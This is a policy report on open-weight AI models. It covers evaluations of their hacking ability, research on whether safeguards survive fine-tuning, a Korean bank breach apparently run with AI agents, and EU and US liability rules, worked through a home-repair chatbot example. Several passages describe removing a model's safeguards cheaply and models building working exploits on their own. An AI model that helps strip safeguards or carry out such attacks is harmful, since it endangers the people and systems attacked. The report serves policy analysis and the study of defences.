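A deployer with no technical staff can use hosted fine-tuning. The deployer uploads examples, and a developer or cloud company uses them to train an adapted copy of a model, which it runs on its own servers. The deployer gets much of the benefit of an adapted model, but the company keeps the weights and can check the examples or close the account.

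### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced models in hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones requiring deep knowledge of security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the second, models attacked simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost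 seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI's estimate also describes the leading open model, and others were further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at release. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest.

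Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking are similar. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The firm Lyptus Research estimated the lag at about 5.7 months (reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). In October, Lee and Barry (2026) used an index that combines several tests and found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

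The gap in overall ability may be smaller. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's estimate the previous October was about three months, so open models were not steadily catching up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older.

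Another way to measure the lag is to count the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a test and an open model first doing the same. *How far behind are open models?* reports that, by this method, DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview. The method may exaggerate the lag, because the first model to pass a given score often does so by chance, and testers usually run more closed models, which makes a closed model more likely to pass first by chance.

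A single release can also change the gap quickly. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

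Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about three weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks by itself, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April because it thought the model was dangerous. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a comparison in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

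Anthropic's caution therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months. They used some of that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with the restricted model. But fixing a flaw takes time, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

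### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers has several kinds of control that it loses over downloaded copies:

- It can monitor requests for signs of misuse.
- It can limit how much each customer uses the model, and ban customers who break the rules.
- It can update the safeguards when somebody finds a way around them. A person with downloaded weights can simply keep the old version.
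- It can withdraw the model.

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still do all of this, but only to its own customers. A deployer who runs the model privately needs nobody's permission. By contrast, police could switch off the hacking tool Imminent Monitor for all 14,500 buyers at once.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's built-in safeguards for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

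A developer last has full control over an open-weight model just before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay shows that the company took the risk seriously, but Fasano and colleagues still judged that the released model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

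### Can safeguards last?

Researchers have tried two main ways of making safeguards survive fine-tuning. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a modifier to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer, and the models resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, 20 times as much as the shop used in the example above.

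This is the most encouraging result so far, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or that the user supplies. The models tested were about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a much larger one might infer more of the missing information. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A shop's chatbot doesn't need information about dangerous viruses, but a good coding model needs information about software flaws to fix them, and that information also helps attackers.

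The other approach, tamper resistance, trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested it, along with another method, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in the test conditions could make the protection fail. A safeguard may therefore seem durable only because its designers did not try the attack that breaks it, and the developer can't repair it after release.

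A safeguard that experts can defeat would still stop people with little skill or patience until someone shared a modified copy of the model, as with filtered image models.

### Who uses open models

The House committees examined how three American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reportedly built its own model on one from Moonshot, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, so it is a modifier as well as a supplier.

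Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. A drone maker or a spyware firm has a sale to record, but a model's developer may have no record of who uses it and no contract through which to set conditions beyond the published licence. Companies can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so the final customer may not know where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee regards such models as harder to trace than Huawei's network equipment or DJI's drones.

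The chairmen want American companies to rely less on China, and they chose their examples with that in mind. All three companies are also much larger than the typical small deployer. The committees found that startups use these models too, but no one can tell from spending figures or contracts how many do.

Download counts give a rough idea of how widely open-weight models are used, but they are better for comparing developers than for estimating the number of deployers. One download can become a service with a million users, while an automated system may download the same model every day for a single project. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, slightly more than American companies' models did.

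AISI points out that open models let deployers keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job and go on using it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Open models can also be cheaper. A long simulated attack cost the institute about $85 with either of two closed Claude models. At advertised prices, the same run would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

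Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one to investigate a breach of its own systems. In such an investigation, the model has to read malicious code and reconstruct the attack, and a closed model's safeguards may block this. Investigators also may not want to send evidence to another company. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights.

### What has not spread

Most individuals can't run the largest open models at home. GLM-5.3, for example, needs 700 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes up one byte, which would require about 22 high-end consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A suitable server typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small users can instead rent one by the hour or pay a hosting company for each request, which can be cheap, as the prices above show. However, they then depend on a supplier that could monitor or refuse them,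 while a well-funded criminal group can avoid this by running its own server.

Small companies also still cannot train a leading model from scratch, so they depend on the few developers that publish weights, and those developers could stop. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither change would affect copies people already have.

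The leading American labs also have stronger models than any they have released. Estimates of how far open models lag mostly compare public models, so they understate the gap between open models and the best AI in existence.

### Evidence of misuse by small actors

The most serious known case began to emerge in South Korea on 30 September 2026. Attackers broke into banks and other financial companies, apparently with AI agents doing much of the work. Two weeks later, the toll was 16 firms and 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026). Shinhan Bank alone reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked.

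*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike thought the attacker who targeted South Korean banks might be one Chinese-speaking person looking for money. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a Chinese program for testing network security, with a DeepSeek model making the decisions. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) quotes President Lee Jae Myung as saying that people could now hack with ease "even without specialized skills".

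The case is strong evidence that cheap AI can help with a large attack, but weaker evidence about who can carry one out. Police had not ruled out an organised group. The attacker had asked an AI tool to write a résumé for a security researcher. If the details were real, the attacker had training, but the details were inconsistent and nobody had verified them. Poor security also helped the attacker. Regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

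It is also unclear how much difference open weights made. The attacker used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The operation therefore also used closed products, whose suppliers could monitor and ban users. Without open models, the attacker might have relied more on closed ones, with a greater risk of being caught or cut off.

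Blanco reports that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the case for banning open models weak, because no serious attack had been publicly tied to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. The next day, CrowdStrike linked the model to the Korean attacks. Lambert's argument still partly holds, since GLM-5.3 seems to have had a secondary role and this was only one case in five weeks. But attacks would also be likely to go unreported if attackers ran models privately, where no developer could see them.

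Other cases are less informative about small users. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that combined a DeepSeek model with Claude Code. Analysts attributed it to suspected Chinese state operators, who had other ways to get hacking skills. Sexual deepfakes remain by far the best-documented harm that small users have done with open-weight models.

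By 8 October, police in Korea had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which were used to hide the attacker's real location. Parliament summoned the heads of the country's five largest commercial banks to answer questions about security, and regulators planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable for it.

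## Who the law holds responsible for a modified open-weight model

When a small firm modifies an open-weight model and sells a service built on it, the firm is the first to be held responsible under both European and American law if a customer is harmed. The original developer can be liable too, but usually only if the fault was in the model before the firm changed it. Courts have heard very few such cases, so liability depends largely on new statutes and on older rulings about machines and books.

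Suppose five people in Dublin start a firm that sells a home-repair chatbot. They download an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tune it on 10 million tokens of repair manuals and charge subscribers €10 a month. One subscriber asks how to replace the heating element in her oven. The chatbot doesn't tell her to switch off the power first, and she gets an electric shock that burns her seriously. Her losses come to €600,000, but the firm has only €50,000 and no insurance.

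### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats the developer as the provider of the model. The firm is the provider of an AI system, because it built the model into a product that it sells under its own name. A business that uses the chatbot at work, such as an appliance-repair company, is a deployer. The injured subscriber has no duties under the Act, because she used the chatbot at home.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Act presumes that a model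 has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The firm's duties depend largely on what it says the chatbot is for. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Software for screening job applicants is high-risk, but a chatbot for fixing ovens at home probably isn't. However, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines also count a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't rule out high-risk uses. The firm could therefore take on much heavier duties by advertising the chatbot as an assistant for any task. If it offers the chatbot only for home repairs, its main duty is to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

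The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. It also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which the European Union found especially burdensome for smaller companies. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support staff training in AI. The amendment did not postpone the duties on model providers, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

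### The exemption for open models

A developer that gives its model away can avoid the duties to keep documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies like the firm and appoint an EU representative. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. The developer must not charge for the model and must publish its weights, its architecture and information about its use, including its limitations. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very large numbers of users to sign a separate agreement. Developers may forbid dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

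The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so whether the developer in the example can use it depends on how much computing power was used to train the original model.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

The AI Act does not say who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

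For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as *C ≈ 6PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the figures are:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- The firm's fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

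The original model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so its developer can use the open-source exemption. The firm's fine-tuning is 500,000 times too small to make the firm a model provider. The calculations for the original training and the fine-tuning use the same number of parameters, so the rule in effect compares their tokens. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, which is more than all repair manuals contain.

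If the firm doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of the 10²³ operations above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. The firm's fine-tuning is still about 8,000 times too small to make it a provider. Oddly, in this example, a firm that knows the original figure can do 63 times as much training before becoming a provider as a firm that doesn't.

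The Commission reasons that training on this scale will probably change a model significantly. It sets the threshold relative to the original model because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computing, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A modifier that reaches it has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model has systemic risk.

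Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a modification can greatly change a model's risks without using much computing. Removing a model's safeguards is one example. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. A regulator could therefore argue that a dangerous change meets the test even if it uses little computing. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with crossing the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

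The firm may also have made its model less safe by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Some of the co-authors work at Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. If training on repair manuals made the chatbot less likely to give warnings, probably nobody in the example broke the AI Act. The original model was too small for the systemic-risk duties, the fine-tuning was too small to make the firm a model provider, and the chatbot was not a high-risk system.

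The firm could become a model provider without doing any training in one case. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and the firm still builds it into a product for sale there, the Commission treats the firm as the provider. The firm's five people would then have to summarise the training data of a model they did not train, which may be impossible if the developer has kept that information secret.

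### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would not affect the copy the firm already has.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office had announced no fines by early December. It expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began,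 according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit that size can examine a few large developers closely, but not thousands of modifiers.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, including the firm's chatbot. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

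Even if an authority investigated the firm, it could not fine it much. A small company's maximum fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, while a large company's is the higher. If the firm earns €400,000 a year and fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the maximum fine is €12,000. The injured subscriber would receive none of it. She can complain to a regulator, but the AI Act gives her no right to compensation.

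### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

An injured person's best claim in Europe is under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and a company cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability.

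The firm is the manufacturer of the chatbot, so it is liable for the full €600,000 if she proves her case. The developer may also be liable as the manufacturer of a component, if the original model was defective and made the chatbot defective. Each liable party owes her the whole sum, so she could collect all of it from a wealthy developer, which could then try to recover a share from the firm.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If university researchers released the model on that basis, she has no claim against them under the directive. The firm is still liable for their mistakes because it put the model into a commercial product.

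The directive doesn't specifically address companies that give away a model's weights and also sell access to the model on their own servers, and no court has ruled on this arrangement. Such a release seems commercial because it advertises the paid service. Many open-weight licences also contain restrictions that may prevent the model from counting as free and open-source software.

If the developer is outside the EU, the directive lets an injured person claim against its importer or authorised representative instead. A model the firm downloaded may have neither. The AI Act's open-source exemption makes this more likely, because it frees the developer from appointing a representative. The subscriber might then win a judgment that is as hard to collect as the European fines against Clearview.

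Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Product-safety rules may define what counts as a substantial modification. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse.

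This test has no compute threshold, and the Commission states that its AI Act guidelines do not apply to liability law. Fine-tuning that costs a few euros could therefore be far too small to matter under the AI Act but still make the modifier fully liable for an injury. For example, if another company bought a copy of the firm's model, trained it to give shorter answers without warnings and sold the result, it would probably be liable as a manufacturer for injuries caused by the missing warnings, but not for defects in parts it did not change.

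A court can order the firm and the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this too difficult for the subscriber to prove.

Open weights also make it easier to tell which company was at fault. An expert can ask the original model and the firm's version the same 100 questions about electrical repairs. If the original gives the warning 98 times and the firm's version gives it 60 times, the fine-tuning probably caused the drop. With a closed model, the expert would need the developer's cooperation, and the developer might already have withdrawn the old version.

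The firm's best defence may be that it supplied information, which the directive does not count as a product. The Court of Justice applied that distinction in 2021 under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

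The firm could argue that, like the newspaper, it gave bad advice. The subscriber could reply that the newspaper printed one wrong word, while the firm sold software designed to produce repair instructions, and the software did not work properly. Her argument seems stronger, particularly because the new directive expressly covers software. But the ruling gives the firm a reason to fight the case, and a seriously injured person may have to wait years for a decision.

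The directive also excludes a business's lost profits. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. If an appliance-repair company loses a contract because of bad advice, it must sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### State laws in the United States

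If the firm were in California, no state law on advanced AI models would apply to it or to the developer of this model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning by the developer. The model in the example used one-sixteenth of that amount. Before releasing a model above the threshold, a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 2027.

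An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have held developers more responsible for modified copies of their models. It would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless whoever fine-tuned it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a rule based on size could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

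Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that lawmakers be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as the number.

California's AB 316 applies to companies of any size. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A firm sued over its chatbot can still deny that the chatbot caused the injury. AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide the blame, so the firm can also argue that the developer should pay part of the damages, and the developer can argue the same about the firm.

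*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that requires providers of operating systems to ask users their age and pass the information to apps. That suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain an open-source system such as a version of Linux may have no user accounts. In 2026 legislators revised a follow-up bill to exclude anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it.

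The same wording in a law on AI models would exempt many open-weight developers, including very large ones. Slater thinks duties should depend on what each party actually knows and controls, and he doesn't argue for a general exemption. Under his approach, the developer would be responsible for testing the model before release and the firm for testing its chatbot.

### What compute thresholds miss

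The European Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capabilities. If better training methods let a developer build a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, for example, SB 53 would not cover it.

The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough. But the guidelines leave a gap for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's answers. The smaller model's developer does not have to count the computing that trained the larger one. The developer may have to count the computing used to generate the answers, but this can be far less.

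Compute thresholds work even less well for modifiers, because the compute used to modify a model indicates very little about how much harm the result can do. The firm used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to modify a model that had taken 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the modified model had the original's abilities.

Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers must publish reports and test for rare catastrophes, because developers can estimate compute before training ends and no regulator can examine every model. But thresholds are a poor way to decide who should compensate someone for an injury.

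### Negligence and product liability in American courts

An American subscriber would probably sue the firm for negligence. She would have to show that the firm did not take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Her case on the first point is strong, because asking the chatbot a few dozen questions about electrical appliances before launch would have cost almost nothing and would probably have revealed the missing warnings.

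She could also sue for a defective product, but the firm could again argue that it only supplied information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as one.

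American courts have started to allow product-liability claims over AI. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot linked to a 14-year-old's suicide. The judge allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas it expressed. A missing safety warning could be treated as either a defect in the app or part of what it expressed.

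Suing the developer would be harder. Under the usual American rule, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective or if the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the finished product. A developer that had never heard of the firm played no part in building the firm's product. The subscriber would therefore have to show that the original model was defective when the developer released it, and a model that usually gives the right warning may not count as defective.

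The developer could also argue that it is not liable because someone else fine-tuned away the model's safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety guard of a plastic-moulding machine, and a young worker's hand was caught in the machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even though the manufacturer knew that customers made this change.

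California law protects manufacturers less, treating a modification as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer that publishes weights so that people can modify them would struggle to argue that. But the subscriber would still have to prove that the original model was defective.

So far, the main claims against developers concern services they run themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may help establish what care a developer must take before release, but it will not settle whether that duty extends to a copy that someone else has modified.

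Claims against the business that uses a chatbot are easier. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The passenger did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, and Air Canada could afford the few hundred dollars it owed him.

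Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and hold a deployer that substantially modified a system liable as a developer. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. For now, the subscriber's chances would depend heavily on which state she lived in.

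### Who could pay in the example

The firm is liable for most of the harms its chatbot might cause, but it has only €50,000. A victim can recover more than that only if someone else is also liable.

| Harm | Who is responsible | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| The subscriber is injured because fine-tuning removed a warning | The firm | The firm, but only €50,000 of the €600,000 |
| The subscriber is injured by a defect already in a large company's model | The firm, and probably the developer in Europe; the developer's liability is less certain in the United States | The developer, if it has assets within the court's reach |
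| The subscriber is injured by a defect in a model that university researchers released non-commercially | In Europe, the firm alone under the directive | The firm, up to €50,000 |
| A repair company's technician follows the chatbot's advice and injures a client | The repair company if its technician was careless, and possibly the firm | The repair company or its insurer |
| A repair company loses a contract because of bad advice | The firm, unless its contract validly limits its liability | The firm, up to €50,000 |
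| A stranger obtains a copy of the firm's model, retrains it and uses it for anonymous fraud | The stranger | Nobody, unless the police find the stranger and the money |

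## Proposals for open-weight models, measured against the record

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. According to Lawfare, the administration was also reportedly weighing an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Technology companies responded with an open letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and its head replied with his own position.

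### The letter and the reply

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July. Microsoft's copy (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Google and OpenAI joined the signatories although both mostly sell closed models.

The letter argues on economic grounds that startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They can also keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one provider. According to the letter, the resulting competition lowers prices for chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

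The signatories also argue that open weights improve security. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need equally good models. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. When many researchers can examine a model, they can find and fix more of its flaws. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard "to trace or reverse". But they oppose a ban and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

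Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights.

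Amodei's second concern was misuse by others. He thought open models might be riskier here because a developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw them after release. He also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

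Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out servers, and Anthropic sells closed models.

Neither side wants a ban, and they disagree mainly about what should happen before anyone has been hurt. Waiting for demonstrated harm works for most drone rules, which a regulator can tighten after the first accidents. It probably works for most AI models too. It is a poor rule for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm would be the pandemic. But testing models before release can hold back a useful one over a danger that never appears. *Responsibility follows control* reports no public evidence as of July 2026 that an open-weight model had made mass-casualty harm much easier, though it predicts that one eventually will.

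### How weights differ from drones and spyware

Unlike drones, which must each be built and have a serial number, model weights are a file whose copies are all identical. A 700-gigabyte model takes about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection. This makes recalls and registers nearly useless and strengthens the case for acting before release. Easy copying also lets a hospital anywhere obtain the same defensive tools as a large company, at no charge. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers can sometimes work out which original model a modified copy came from, but this does not identify the individual copy.

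A model also has many uses. American law on stalkerware depends on a product's primary purpose, a test that doesn't work for a model that can find software flaws for both banks and criminals. This favours rules on particular uses. It also makes restricting the model itself more harmful, since every lawful use is lost along with the harmful ones. However, a flaw in the original model can spread to all the products built on it, so fixing it before release is worth more than fixing a flaw in a single-purpose tool.

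Finally, a single misuse of an open-weight model could do far more harm than a misuse of the earlier technologies. A careless drone pilot might bring down an aircraft, but a virus engineered with a model's help could kill millions. No offender could compensate the victims, and some would not care about prison, so prevention matters more than punishment. However, the evidence for such harm is still mostly theoretical, while companies already benefit from open models. The danger justifies strict rules for the few models that might cause such harm, but gives little reason to restrict the others.

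### Does publishing a model count as control?

*Responsibility follows control* would hold each party responsible for the choices it controlled. Its author, who founded the Drupal software project, does not think the project is to blame when someone uses its software to run a fraudulent website. But the project controls how it handles reports of security flaws, so it is responsible for that. By the same reasoning, an AI developer is responsible for testing and release, and a user for deliberate misuse.

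Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and a year later someone removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer could do nothing by the day of the attack, but before release it could have tested a copy without safeguards or kept the weights private. The developer therefore controls a risk when it decides whether to publish, though it doesn't control any particular crime.

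It makes more sense to judge developers by what they knew and could have done when they gave up control than by whether they still have it. If responsibility ended with control, a developer could escape it by giving up control. NSO was liable partly because it ran the attacks through its own service, and DJI dropped its location limits while telling pilots that responsibility was theirs. Under such a rule, a company that hosts a closed model would be responsible for misuse it failed to notice, but it could avoid that responsibility by publishing the weights, which would leave it unable to notice any misuse.

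Liability for foreseeable misuse can also go too far, because almost any misuse of a general model is foreseeable, and a developer that had to pay for all of it would never publish. A fairer measure is how much harm the release added. If criminals could carry out 100 attacks a year with existing tools and the model raises that to 110, the release accounts for ten. Tse and colleagues warn, however, that small increases can add up over successive releases. Ten releases that each raised the number of attacks by 10% would multiply it by 2.6, even though each looked acceptable compared with the last.

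### Testing and staged release

The testing proposals would have developers check whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the results would determine how they could release them. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green models can be released in full, yellow ones need a staged or restricted release, and red ones stay unpublished.

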